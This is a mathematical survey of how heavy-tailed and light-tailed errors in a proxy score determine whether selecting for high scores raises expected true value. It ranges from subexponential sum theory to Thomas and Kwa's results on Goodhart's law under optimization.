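An extreme score keeps some influence if the error multiplies the true value instead of adding to it. Let the score be V × W, where V is positive and W is an independent factor whose density falls as 1/w^(ρ+1). The likelihood of a score t, given a true value v, is then proportional to

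(1/v) × (v/t)^(ρ+1) = v^ρ / t^(ρ+1).

As the score grows, the distribution of V therefore approaches its original distribution reweighted by v^ρ. Andrade and O'Hagan call this partial rejection. For example, if V is exponential with mean 1 and ρ is 2, the reweighted density is proportional to v²e^(−v), which has mean 3. A very high score raises the expected true value from 1 to about 3, but increasing the score further adds almost nothing. The error in this proxy, V(W − 1), is not independent of V.

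O'Hagan and Pericchi wrote in 2012 that the proofs covered only models much simpler than those statisticians routinely use. Gagnon describes later extensions to regression and other models, with proofs that are mostly long and technical.

### The single big jump

Probabilists studied the same rule using sums of independent quantities with a common distribution. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2008), in *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, trace the idea of a subexponential distribution to V. P. Chistyakov, who published it in 1964. In symbols, the condition given earlier is P(X₁ + X₂ > t) ~ 2P(X > t), where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as t grows. Their textbook, *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (2013), centers on this condition and includes applications to queues, insurance and branching populations.

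A power-law example shows why two moderate values rarely combine to pass a high threshold. Suppose that P(X > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1. A single value then has a 1 in 2,500 chance of exceeding 50, and if it does, a 1 in 4 chance of also exceeding 100. A second, independent value still has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of exceeding 50. A sum above 100 is therefore much more likely to come from one value above 100 than from two values above 50.

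Other combinations, such as 20 and 80, do not change the conclusion. The sum of two such values exceeds 100 with a probability of about 2.1 in 10,000, and both values exceed 10 in only about 1 in 70 of those cases. When the sum exceeds 10,000, both values exceed 100 in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

According to the textbook, the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, as is the product of three independent normal ones. For two exponentials with mean 1, the product exceeds t whenever both variables exceed √t, so the probability that it exceeds t is at least e^(−2√t). This bound falls more slowly than any exponential in t. An error that is the product of several factors can therefore have a heavy tail even if none of the factors does.

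### From two copies to value and error

Value and error usually have different distributions. Suppose that the error X is subexponential and that V's tail is negligible beside it, meaning that P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero. Then extreme scores are almost exactly as common as extreme errors:

P(V + X > t) ~ P(X > t).

The proof uses the fact that every subexponential variable is long-tailed, which means that for any fixed a, the ratio P(X > t + a)/P(X > t) tends to 1 as t grows. If P(X > t) = 1/t², for example, raising the threshold by 10 reduces the probability by 17% at t = 100 but by only 0.2% at t = 10,000. The ratio still tends to 1 if we replace a with a shift h that grows slowly enough with t. For the tail 1/t², h = √t works.

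Foss and colleagues use h as the boundary between small and large values. If h is at most t/2, then V and X cannot both be below h when their sum exceeds t, so

P(V + X > t) = P(V ≤ h, V + X > t) + P(X ≤ h, V + X > t) + P(V > h, X > h, V + X > t).

- **Small value, V ≤ h.** The error must exceed t − h, so the probability is at most P(X > t − h). It is at least P(−h ≤ V ≤ h) × P(X > t + h), because those two events together guarantee a sum above t. Both bounds are asymptotically equal to P(X > t).
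- **Small error, X ≤ h.** The value must exceed t − h. By assumption this is negligible beside P(X > t − h), and therefore beside P(X > t).
- **Both above h.** Beyond h, V's tail is a vanishing fraction of X's. The probability is therefore a vanishing fraction of what it would be if a second copy of X replaced V. Subexponentiality already makes the probability for two copies negligible beside P(X > t).

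Only the case of a small value and a large error remains. The proof is simpler still if V is light enough that P(V > h) is negligible beside P(X > t). The last two cases are then negligible at once, and Foss and colleagues need only long-tailedness, not subexponentiality. A normal value with a power-law error easily meets this stronger condition on V. Foss and Richards add that, under the same condition, extreme scores are as common as extreme errors even if V and X depend on each other.

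### What happens to the lighter term

The same bounds give the distribution of V among items that pass the cutoff. Fix any number v. For an item with V ≤ v to score above t, its error must exceed roughly t, and long-tailedness makes the exact amount unimportant. By independence,

P(V ≤ v and U > t) ~ P(V ≤ v) × P(X > t).

Dividing by P(U > t), which is asymptotically P(X > t), gives

P(V ≤ v | U > t) → P(V ≤ v).

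As the cutoff rises, the distribution of true value among the items that pass it approaches the distribution in the whole population. Errors make up the rest of their scores. The items that pass have very large errors, and because error is independent of value, selecting them in the limit raises average true value no more than choosing at random would.

If V has the heavier tail instead, the true value supplies nearly all of the excess, and the errors of the selected items look like those of the other items.

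The rule also applies when both tails are heavy, as long as the ratio of the lighter tail function to the heavier one tends to zero. Suppose V is a standard lognormal variable and the error again has tail 1/x². Both have about a 1% chance of exceeding 10. The error is about 48 times as likely as the value to exceed 100, and about 400,000 times as likely to exceed 1,000. Someone who had seen only scores around 10 would have no reason to attribute high scores to the error, but a score of 1,000 is almost certainly due to it.

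A limiting distribution doesn't fully determine what happens to the average. Even if the chance that true value supplied the whole score tends to zero, that event would bring a gain of about t, and t times its probability might not be small. To prove that expected value also returns to its original level, Desgagné and Angers require v × f_V(v), not just f_V(v), to become negligible beside f_X(v). Two power laws with close exponents can fail this test. Thomas and Kwa's 2023 theorem on expected value requires a similar gap between the tails.

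### An exact score and a cutoff

The Bayesian results describe items that score exactly t, while the theory of sums describes all items that score above t. They agree here because the items above t are a mixture of groups with exact scores s > t. If the distribution of V is close to the original one at every sufficiently high exact score, it is also close in the mixture.

A result about scores above a high cutoff does not always hold for exact scores. For example, suppose the error is heavy-tailed but takes only whole-number values, while true value V is normal. Among scores above a cutoff, the distribution of V approaches its original distribution as the cutoff rises. But if the score is exactly 1,000.3, V must be 0.3 plus a whole number, and the same is true of any higher score ending in .3. A result about exact scores therefore needs the error's density to be smooth in the tail, in addition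 to a regular tail function.

Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, supply such a condition by bringing the theory of sums into the Bayesian problem. They require f_X(t − v)/f_X(t) to tend to 1 for every fixed v, and the density of the sum of two independent copies of X to approach 2f_X(t). If V's density is also negligible beside X's in both tails, they prove that the density of the score, f_U(t), is asymptotically f_X(t). The distribution of V given an exact score then follows from Bayes' rule:

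f(v | U = t) = f_V(v) × f_X(t − v)/f_U(t) → f_V(v).

Earlier work by Andrade and O'Hagan relied on power-law tails. The conditions with subexponential densities also allow lighter tails, such as the lognormal, as long as they are heavier than exponential.

When one term is normal and the other is Cauchy, expected true value depends on whether we condition on an exact score or on all scores above a cutoff. With a normal value and a Cauchy error, it is about 2/t at a score of exactly t, but only about 1/t for all scores above t. The average is lower because half of the scores above a high cutoff are more than twice the cutoff, where expected true value is smaller. With a Cauchy value and a normal error, expected true value is finite at every exact score t, at about t − 2/t, but infinite above any cutoff, because the tail of the Cauchy distribution is too heavy to have a finite average.

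## Borderline cases: exponential tails and nearly equal heavy tails

If the error's log-density steepens without limit, expected true value keeps growing with the score. If the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than the value's, expected true value returns to its ordinary level. Exponential errors are the borderline between these cases, with expected true value staying a fixed amount above its ordinary level however high the score. Another borderline case occurs when value and error follow power laws with similar exponents. Expected true value can then grow with the score even though the large term is almost always the error.

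### A fixed gain under exponential error

Suppose the error has density λe^(−λx) for positive x. Its average is 1/λ instead of zero, which only shifts every score by the same amount. For a score of exactly t, the density of V is proportional to

f_V(v) × e^(−λ(t − v)) = e^(−λt) × f_V(v) e^(λv), for v ≤ t.

The factor e^(−λt) is the same for every v, so it cancels. The score then affects the distribution of V only through the condition v ≤ t, which hardly restricts V when t is large, provided that e^(λV) has a finite average. The distribution of V therefore approaches its original distribution reweighted by e^(λv) and rescaled to total one, which is called exponential tilting. With an exponential error, attributing one more unit of the score to value and one less to error multiplies the likelihood of the error by e^λ, whether the score is 10 or 1,000.

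If V is standard normal, the tilted density is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) × e^(λv), and therefore to e^(−(v − λ)²/2).

This is a normal distribution with mean λ and the same standard deviation as before. With λ = 1, the expected true value rises from 0 towards a limit of 1. It is 0.71 at a score of 2, 0.94 at 3 and 0.996 at 4. About 3% of items score above 4, and ranking them by score is almost no help in finding the best ones. At a score of 100, about 99 points are error.

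For a normal value with standard deviation σ_V, the same calculation gives a limiting gain of λσ_V². An exponential error has standard deviation σ_X = 1/λ, so the gain is σ_V²/σ_X. In the earlier exam example, σ_V was 12 and σ_X was 6. If the errors are exponential with the same standard deviation, no score can raise the expected true value by more than 24 points. For a score of 130, the best guess is 120.5, close to the 124 we found with normal errors. For a score of 160, the best guess is 124, compared with 148 for normal errors.

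Selecting above a cutoff gives the same limit. The tail function of an exponential error is also exponential, so P(X ≥ t − v) contributes the same factor e^(λv).

The error need not be exactly exponential. It is enough, for a cutoff, that P(X > t − v)/P(X > t) tends to e^(λv) for every fixed v. The basic result comes from a 1965 paper by Leo Breiman, the statistician who later developed random forests. Cline (1986), in *Convolution Tails, Product Tails and Domains of Attraction*, restates it for sums:

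P(V + X > t) ~ E[e^(λV)] × P(X > t).

It requires e^(γV) to have a finite average for some γ greater than λ, so the value's tail must fall at a strictly faster exponential rate than the error's. The normal distribution meets this condition for every λ. For a standard normal V and λ = 1, the factor E[e^(λV)] is e^(1/2), so extreme scores are about 1.65 times as common as extreme errors. When the error is subexponential and the value's tail is negligible by comparison, this ratio is 1.

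If we count only items with V ≤ v, the same argument gives

P(V ≤ v and U > t) ~ E[e^(λV); V ≤ v] × P(X > t),

where the expectation counts only outcomes with V ≤ v. Dividing this by the previous result gives the tilted distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the corresponding limit for exact scores when true value is bounded.

*Mon théorème préféré* (Opitz, 2026) presents the result alongside Breiman's original version for products, in which one factor has a power-law tail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the power-law tail into an exponential one. This explains the partial rejection we saw earlier when errors multiply the true value, because reweighting the distribution of V by v^ρ exponentially tilts the distribution of ln V at rate ρ.

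### When value also has an exponential tail

Suppose V is exponential with rate 2 and the error is exponential with rate 1. Tilting turns the density 2e^(−2v) into e^(−v), so the expected true value rises from 0.5 to 1. In general, if value has rate μ and error has a lower rate λ, the tilted value has rate μ − λ and mean 1/(μ − λ). This limiting mean grows without bound as the rates approach each other.

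Here are the expected true values for an error of rate 1:

| Rate of the value | At a score of 10 | At a score of 20 | At a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 90.0 |

Value's share of the score is similar at a score of 10 for value rates of 1.1, 1 and 0.9, although it eventually approaches zero, one half and one, respectively. With a value rate of 1.1, only about 1 in 3,000 items scores above 10, and 1 in 50 million above 20. Someone who knew only that the value and error rates were within 10% of each other could not tell which limit applied, but might never see a score high enough for the difference to matter much.

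When the rates are equal, every split of an exact score is equally likely. Gamma distributions generalize this case. Their densities are proportional to z^(k−1) e^(−λz) for positive z, where k is the shape and λ is the rate. If k is a whole number, such a variable is the sum of k independent exponentials. Let value have shape k, error have shape m, and both have rate λ. The likelihood of a true value v is then proportional to

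v^(k−1) e^(−λv) × (t − v)^(m−1) e^(−λ(t − v)) = e^(−λt) × v^(k−1) (t − v)^(m−1).

The exponential factors again combine into a constant, so the fraction v/t has the same distribution at every score, a Beta distribution with parameters k and m.

On average, true value makes up k/(k + m) of the score. The variance of a gamma variable is k/λ², so this fraction equals the reliability R in Kelley's formula. Kelley's straight line therefore gives the exact expected true value at every score, even though neither term is normal. But the standard deviation around that line grows in proportion to the score, whereas with normal terms it was constant. If value has shape 3 and error has shape 1, the expected true value is 7.5 at a score of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.9. At a score of 100 it is 75, with a standard deviation of 19.

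Denuit and Robert (2020), in *Ultimate Behavior of Conditional Mean Risk Sharing for Independent Compound Panjer-Katz Sums*, find the same averages in an insurance problem. Each participant in a pool pays the expected size of their own loss, given the pool's total loss. If all the losses are gamma-distributed with the same rate, each participant pays a fixed fraction of the total. If one participant's rate is lower than all the others', that participant's fraction approaches one as the total grows.

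### Curvature, not heaviness

Gamma terms are light-tailed, but they never settle into a fixed split. Lehtomaa's work on two non-negative terms with the same distribution explains why. The split depends on the curvature of the log density far out in the tail. If the density is eventually log-concave, each term's share of a large sum tends to one half. If it is eventually log-convex, meaning that its log density falls less and less steeply, one term makes up nearly the whole sum, and it is equally likely to be either one.

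Both results need a further condition, because the curvature may be too weak to concentrate the probability. A sufficient condition is that, for any uneven split of a sum t, the product of t and the difference between the slopes at the two parts grows without limit as t grows. For gamma terms, the slope at z is λ − (k − 1)/z, so this product stays constant and the share keeps its Beta distribution. Power laws don't meet this condition either, but Lehtomaa shows by direct calculation that one term still makes up nearly all of the sum.

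*Extreme deviations and applications* gives a related result for log-concave densities that meet some extra regularity conditions. It calls the even split "democratic" because each term contributes about equally to a large sum.

Curvature often leads to the same prediction as heaviness, because the usual heavy-tailed densities are eventually log-convex and the normal density is log-concave. Lehtomaa constructs a pair for which the two disagree:

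- A density proportional to exp(−x + √x) has the heavier tail, but is log-concave. Two such terms share a large sum evenly.
- A density proportional to exp(−x − √x) has the lighter tail, but is log-convex. One of two such terms takes nearly the whole of a large sum.

At x = 100, the second density is about 80 million times smaller than the first. Yet for a sum of 100, the second density makes a completely one-sided split about 63 times as likely as an even split. For the first density, the even split is more likely by the same factor. Both distributions are light-tailed, so a light tail does not rule out a single big jump.

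As in the gamma calculation, multiplying both densities by e^(−x) makes large values much rarer but doesn't change how a given sum divides. In any split of an exact sum t, the two factors multiply to e^(−t), which is the same for every split and so cancels. Two terms with density proportional to exp(−x − √x) therefore split a sum exactly as two terms with density proportional to exp(−√x) would, even though only the latter are heavy-tailed.

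Because of the same cancellation, small algebraic factors can change how the score splits. For tails of the form z^(−c) e^(−λz) with c less than 1, the share approaches a Beta distribution, so every kind of split has some probability. If c is greater than 1, the probability moves to the two ends, where one component makes up nearly all of the score. The inverse Gaussian distribution, often used to model waiting times, has c = 3/2, so it also produces single big jumps despite its light tail.

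However, the smaller term does not keep its ordinary distribution in these light-tailed jumps. For the density exp(−x − √x), a large sum tilts the smaller term by e^x, leaving a density proportional to exp(−√x). Its mean rises from 0.65 to 6. Cline's theorems on light-tailed distributions of this kind include the corresponding result for cutoffs:

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) ~ 2E[e^(λX)] × P(X > t).

For subexponential variables, the factor is just 2. In this example, where λ is 1, the factor is about 8.8 because the smaller term often adds the last few units needed to pass the threshold.

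*Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) contrasts the single big jump with the usual light-tailed case, in which the distributions of all the terms change so that the required sum becomes typical. The density exp(−x − √x) has elements of both, since one term makes the jump and the other's distribution is tilted.

Lehtomaa's criterion applies to terms with the same distribution. If value had density exp(−x + √x) and error had density exp(−x − √x), the likelihood of a true value v given a score t would be proportional to exp(√v − √(t − v)). This increases up to v = t, so value would supply nearly all of a high score. The difference between the tails determines the split, even though both fall at almost the same exponential rate.

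Reliability engineers describe the same distinction using the failure rate, f(z)/P(Z > z). If Z is the lifetime of a machine, this is the rate at which machines that have survived to z break down. Log-convex densities have decreasing failure rates. For example, a Pareto variable with P(Z > z) = 1/z² has a log-convex density and a failure rate of 2/z. A misprint in Lehtomaa's paper reverses the direction and associates log-convex densities with increasing failure rates.

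### Two power laws

For power laws, we need to distinguish the chance that true value is the large term from the expected true value. Suppose that error X and true value V have tails P(X ≥ t) = t^(−2) and P(V ≥ t) = t^(−2.5) for t ≥ 1. Without selection, the average true value is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67.

An error of at least 10,000 has probability 1 in 100 million, and a true value that large has probability 1 in 10 billion. Among items that score at least 10,000, the true value is therefore the large term only about 1% of the time. In those cases it averages about 16,700 (1.67 × 10,000), which brings the expected true value across all selected items to about 167, a hundred times its level without selection.

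The other 99% of selected items have true values of ordinary size.

To find the general rule, let the error's tail function be t^(−a) and the value's be t^(−b), with both exponents above 1, and call g = b − a the gap. If g is positive, the chance that value is the large term is approximately

t^(−b) / t^(−a) = t^(−g).

Given that V exceeds t, its average is bt/(b − 1). Multiplying the two gives the contribution of these cases to expected true value:

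t^(−g) × bt/(b − 1) = [b/(b − 1)] × t^(1−g).

In the remaining cases the error is large and V has nearly its original average, which for this distribution is also b/(b − 1). The total is therefore approximately

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ [b/(b − 1)] × (1 + t^(1−g)).

The gap determines what happens as the cutoff rises.

- **Gap of zero.** Value and error are equally likely to be the large term. Expected true value grows in proportion to the cutoff.
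- **Gap between zero and one.** The chance that value is the large term tends to zero, and so does its average share. But expected true value still grows without limit, as t^(1−g).
- **Gap of exactly one.** The chance falls as 1/t while the size of the prize grows as t. Their product is constant, so expected true value keeps a fixed gain, as it did with exponential error.
- **Gap above one.** The prize does not grow fast enough to make up for its rarity. Expected true value returns to its original level.

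With an error exponent of 2 and a cutoff of 10,000, the numbers are as follows.

| Gap | Chance that value is the large term | Average V without selection | Average V above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | about 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.67 | 167 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001% | 1.40 | 1.41 |

The expectation changes behavior at a gap of one because it weights each true value by its size. Multiplying a density by v lowers its tail exponent by one, so a true value with exponent b counts towards the expectation as if its exponent were b − 1. This is below the error's exponent a whenever the gap is less than one. Denuit and Robert use this reweighting, known as size-biasing, and treat gaps above and below one separately in their proof. Their theorem shows only that the lighter term's share vanishes for any positive gap, so it doesn't show whether the true value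 grows slowly or not at all.

When the gap is zero, the scales of the two terms also matter. Doubling the scale of the value multiplies its tail function by 2^a, so with exponents of 2, value is the large term 80% of the time. Its average share of the score is then also 80%, the same as for a normal value with twice the standard deviation of a normal error. But here value supplies nearly all of the score in 80% of cases and very little in the rest. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) proves that one term dominates for any fixed number of identically distributed terms with exponents below 2.

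El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same pair of power laws, but measure the correlation between score and true value among the selected items. When value has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1. When error has the heavier tail and the gap between the exponents is less than two, they state that the correlation becomes negative and approaches zero. But the constant in their formula has the sign they give it only when the gap is above one. With tail exponents of 3 for error and 3.5 for value, for example, the correlation is positive. This agrees with the calculation above, in which expected true value keeps rising with the score when the gap is below one. So a heavier-tailed error does not by itself make further selection harmful on average.

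An error may also be the sum of many small power-law errors. Its distribution then looks normal near the middle, but far enough out, one large part makes up most of the total. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) reviews Nagaev's formula for the changeover. For n parts with finite variance and a suitable power-law tail, the chance of a large total is approximately the chance under a normal distribution with the same variance as the total, plus n times the chance that a given part is that large.

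For example, if a proxy's total error is the sum of 1,000 independent errors, each with a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, then a single large error and a normal accumulation of small ones are equally likely to push the total about 3.6 standard deviations above its mean. At 5 standard deviations, the single large error is nearly 200 times as likely. A proxy built from many parts can therefore have a total error that looks normal except in the most extreme 1 in several thousand cases, and still behave as a heavy-tailed proxy under strong selection.

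### One value distribution, three kinds of error

The difference between the error tails is easiest to see with the distribution of value fixed, so let V be standard normal. We already know that the expected value of V given the score is half the score when the error is normal with variance 1, and that it approaches 1 as the score grows when the error is exponential with rate 1.

For a power-law error with tail exponent 3, the density falls as 1/x⁴, and the same steps as in the Cauchy case give an expected true value of about 4/t. For bounded values and a general tail exponent a, Gui and colleagues derive a gain of about (a + 1) × Var(V)/t at an exact score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain a × Var(V)/t for uniformly distributed values selected above a cutoff.

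The table uses a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom as the power-law error.

| Error | Expected V at U = 10 | At U = 20 | At U = 40 | Chance of scoring at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Power law, tail exponent 3 | about 0.4 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 | 1 in 900 |

The normal and exponential errors have the same standard deviation, so the two proxies have the same reliability and the same correlation with true value across the whole population. A user could not tell from either statistic that a score of 10 implies an expected true value of 5 with normal error but 1 with exponential error. The frequency of high scores is more informative. If true value is known to be standard normal, even a few scores of 10 among a million items would be strong evidence against normal error, and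 therefore against estimating true value as half the score.

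## The rule applied to optimized proxies, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa asked what happens when someone selects for high scores on purpose, whereas the statisticians and probabilists had asked what to conclude from a high score or a large sum that happened to occur. Thomas and Kwa modeled optimization as selecting the items that score above a cutoff t, and studied how the expected true value of those items changes as t rises. They described the results informally in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and proved them in a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. They included the proofs again in their 2024 paper with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also published an analysis in 2024, but studied the correlation between score and true value instead of expected true value.

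### A condition for gaining nothing

Let V and X be independent. Thomas and Kwa's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so under very strong selection on the score, expected true value is close to what it would be with no selection. The third assumption is that the tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t.

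Under weaker conditions, the distribution of true value among selected items returns to its original form, but the average may not. According to the follow-up, its authors had not seen these results elsewhere, although Desgagné and Angers's earlier result for exact scores is closely related.

A modest difference in scale can satisfy the third assumption. The 2023 post describes two heavy tails of the same shape, where a given amount of selection increases value only half as much as it increases error. Suppose that P(X > x) = exp(−√x) and that V is distributed like X/2, so that P(V > v) = exp(−√(2v)). An error above 100 is then 63 times as likely as a value above 100. At 1,000 the ratio is nearly 500,000, and as the threshold t rises, the ratio eventually outgrows every power of t. With power-law tails, by contrast, halving the scale changes the ratio only by a constant factor.

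One reader replied to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* by objecting to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome that is merely no better than not optimizing. The objection is fair for the theorem, because selecting above a cutoff does no harm on average when errors are independent.

### The proof, region by region

The expected true value of the selected items is

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f_V(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv.

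Dividing the numerator and denominator by P(X ≥ t) replaces each P(X ≥ t − v) with Q(v) = P(X ≥ t − v)/P(X ≥ t), which is how many times as likely an item with true value v is to pass the cutoff as an item with true value 0. If Q were 1 for every v, the numerator would equal E[V] and the denominator would equal 1. The proof shows that the effect of Q's departures from 1 vanishes as t grows.

It splits the range of V at −h(t), h(t) and t − h(t), where h is the boundary from the proof for sums. Because h grows without limit, almost every item eventually has a true value between −h(t) and h(t). It also grows slowly enough that Q stays close to 1 in that range. Foss and colleagues show how to construct h for any long-tailed error. For each whole number n, they choose a point x_n beyond which moving the threshold by n changes the error's tail function by at most a fraction 1/n. They then set h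 equal to n between x_n and x_(n+1). For an error with tail 1/x², x_n is a little over 2n², so h(t) grows roughly as √(t/2).

When V is below −h(t), Q is less than 1, so these items pass less often than ordinary ones and contribute less to the average, in absolute value, than they did before selection. Because V has a finite mean, their contribution before selection shrinks to zero as h(t) grows, so their contribution after selection does too.

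When the true value V is between −h(t) and h(t), the error's tail is so flat that a higher V hardly improves an item's chance of passing. This region therefore contributes almost what it would without selection, and its contribution tends to E[V] as t grows.

If V lies between h(t) and t − h(t), the error must also exceed h(t). Subexponentiality makes it very unlikely that two moderately large terms produce the score, but here the probability has to remain negligible after we multiply it by v. The published proof replaces v by its upper limit t. This is too loose when h grows very slowly, as it must for errors whose tails are barely heavier than exponential, so the proof's bound can fail. The theorem still holds because a more general lemma by Foss and colleagues covers this region. We apply the lemma to the positive part of V's distribution reweighted by v, which still has a lighter tail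 than the error.

Above t − h(t), value supplies nearly the whole score and the error can be ordinary. Q is never more than 1/P(X ≥ t), so the contribution is at most

∫ v f_V(v) dv / P(X ≥ t), with the integral running from t − h(t) upwards.

This tends to zero by the third assumption. The same steps without the factor v show that the denominator of the original fraction tends to 1, which completes the proof.

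For a numerical example, let P(V > v) = 1/(2v⁴) for v of at least 1, with a mirror image below −1, so that V averages zero. Let the error have tail 1/x² and take h(t) = √t. The regions then contribute the following amounts to the average true value of the selected items:

| True value | Cutoff 100 | Cutoff 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | −0.0005 | −0.0000006 |
| Between −h(t) and h(t) | 0.0396 | 0.0004 |
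| Between h(t) and t − h(t) | 0.0010 | 0.0000007 |
| Above t − h(t) | 0.0071 | 0.00007 |
| Total | 0.047 | 0.0005 |

### Why the factor must be more than linear

In ordinary subexponential theory, it is enough that P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero. The theorem on averages requires a stronger condition because the true values in the region above t − h(t) are all about t or more. As with two power laws, these items stop contributing to the average only if their proportion falls faster than 1/t.

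Integration by parts gives the exact requirement:

∫ v f_V(v) dv = t P(V > t) + ∫ P(V > v) dv, with both integrals running from t upwards.

Both terms on the right must be negligible compared with P(X > t). A power p greater than 1 guarantees this for any error. According to a footnote in the follow-up, a slightly weaker condition would be enough.

### How quickly the gain disappears

The theorem gives a limit but no speed. For an error with a power-law tail of exponent α, P(X ≥ t − v) is proportional to (t − v)^(−α). If v is small compared with t, this is approximately t^(−α)(1 + αv/t). The expected true value is then about

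(E[V] + α E[V²]/t) / (1 + α E[V]/t) ≈ E[V] + α Var(V)/t.

The gain over no selection is therefore about α × Var(V)/t, so doubling the cutoff halves it. In the example above, where α and Var(V) are both 2, this gives 0.04 at a cutoff of 100. The approximation leaves out the rare items with true values near or above 100, which account for nearly all of the remaining 0.007. Their contribution is negligible only if value's tail is light enough. For two power laws, value's exponent has to exceed the error's by more than 2.

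For a power-law error, α/t is the failure rate at t. Once an error's failure rate is small, the gain is roughly Var(V) times that rate, whatever the error's distribution. For a lognormal error, the failure rate falls approximately as (ln t)/t, so the gain disappears a little more slowly than with a power law.

### When optimization succeeds without limit

Thomas and Kwa also proved a converse. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit for any independent V that has a finite mean and no upper bound, even if V has a very light tail. The condition means that each further unit of error eventually becomes rarer by an ever larger factor. For example, a standard normal error is about 110 times less likely to exceed 5 than to exceed 4, and about 40,000 times less likely to exceed 11 than to exceed 10. Kwa and colleagues say this generalizes an earlier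 result by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which covered normal and bounded errors.

For the proof, choose any target c, however high. An item with V below c needs an error above t − c, so it passes with probability at most P(X ≥ t − c). An item with V above c + 1 passes with probability at least P(X ≥ t − c − 1). Among the selected items, the ratio of those below c to those above c + 1 is therefore at most

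[P(X ≥ t − c)/P(X ≥ t − c − 1)] × [P(V < c)/P(V > c + 1)].

The right-hand factor is fixed, and the left-hand factor tends to zero by assumption, so items below c make up a vanishing fraction of the selection. Selection also favors higher values among these items, so their average never falls below E[V | V < c], and they can lower the overall average only slightly. The expected true value therefore eventually exceeds c, whatever c is.

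The error's tail has to fall steadily as well as fast. Suppose the error takes only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−x^1.5), and that V is standard normal. The error's tail then falls faster than any exponential. At a cutoff of 100, the most likely way to pass is an error of 64 and a true value of about 36. At a cutoff of 120, an error of 128 is more likely than an error of 64 with a true value of at least 56, so expected true value drops back to about zero. It rises again once the cutoff is above 128. The expectation keeps rising and falling in this way and has no limit. The follow-up mentions this problem with "jumpy" tails, and notes that the proof also works with steps of a fixed length other than one unit.

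### What lies between the theorems

The 2023 post advises against optimizing too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but says one can go "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed. The two theorems do not cover all of these cases. An exponential error is light-tailed by the usual definition, yet P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to a positive constant instead of zero, and expected true value levels off. A subexponential error whose tail is too close to the true value's also falls outside both theorems, as does a heavy-tailed error too irregular to be subexponential.

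The main theorem also applies, with V and X exchanged, to proxies whose true value has the heavier tail. If the true value V is subexponential, and the error X has a finite mean and a tail lighter by more than a linear factor, then E[X | U ≥ t] tends to E[X] as t grows, so all further increases in the average score come from true value. Even a heavy-tailed error is therefore harmless in the limit if true value has a sufficiently heavier tail.

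Kwa and colleagues checked both theorems on synthetic data using best-of-N selection, drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. They varied N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials for each setting. True value had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and true value was about 0.89 across all candidates.

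With normal errors, the true value of the selected candidate rose steadily with N. With lognormal errors or t-distributed errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it rose and then declined, usually starting at an N between 100 and 1,000. When the error had 5 degrees of freedom and the true value had 10, the peak came only near the end of the range of N. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never produced a significant gain in true value.

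The paper calls these results consistent with the theorems, but when the true value is t-distributed and the error is lognormal, the theoretical limit is the opposite of the observed result. A t-distribution has a power-law tail, which is heavier than any lognormal tail, so the true value must eventually overtake the error as the score grows. If the error is a standard lognormal rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, this happens only at scores of around 10 million, which have a probability of roughly 1 in 10^63. At any observable score, the lognormal error behaves as if it had the heavier tail.

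### Correlation among the items that pass

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and true value among selected items vanishes, as it does when value and error are normally distributed, and strong when the correlation becomes negative. With a uniform value and an exponential error, the correlation is exactly zero once the cutoff exceeds the highest possible true value.

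The strong law is clearest when true value is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that as the cutoff increases, expected true value first rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the level it had without selection. The table shows an exact calculation for an error with tail exponent 2.5, the exponent in their plots, scaled so that score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 in the whole population.

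| Fraction kept | Average true value | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Top 48% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Top 25% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.52 | −0.01 |

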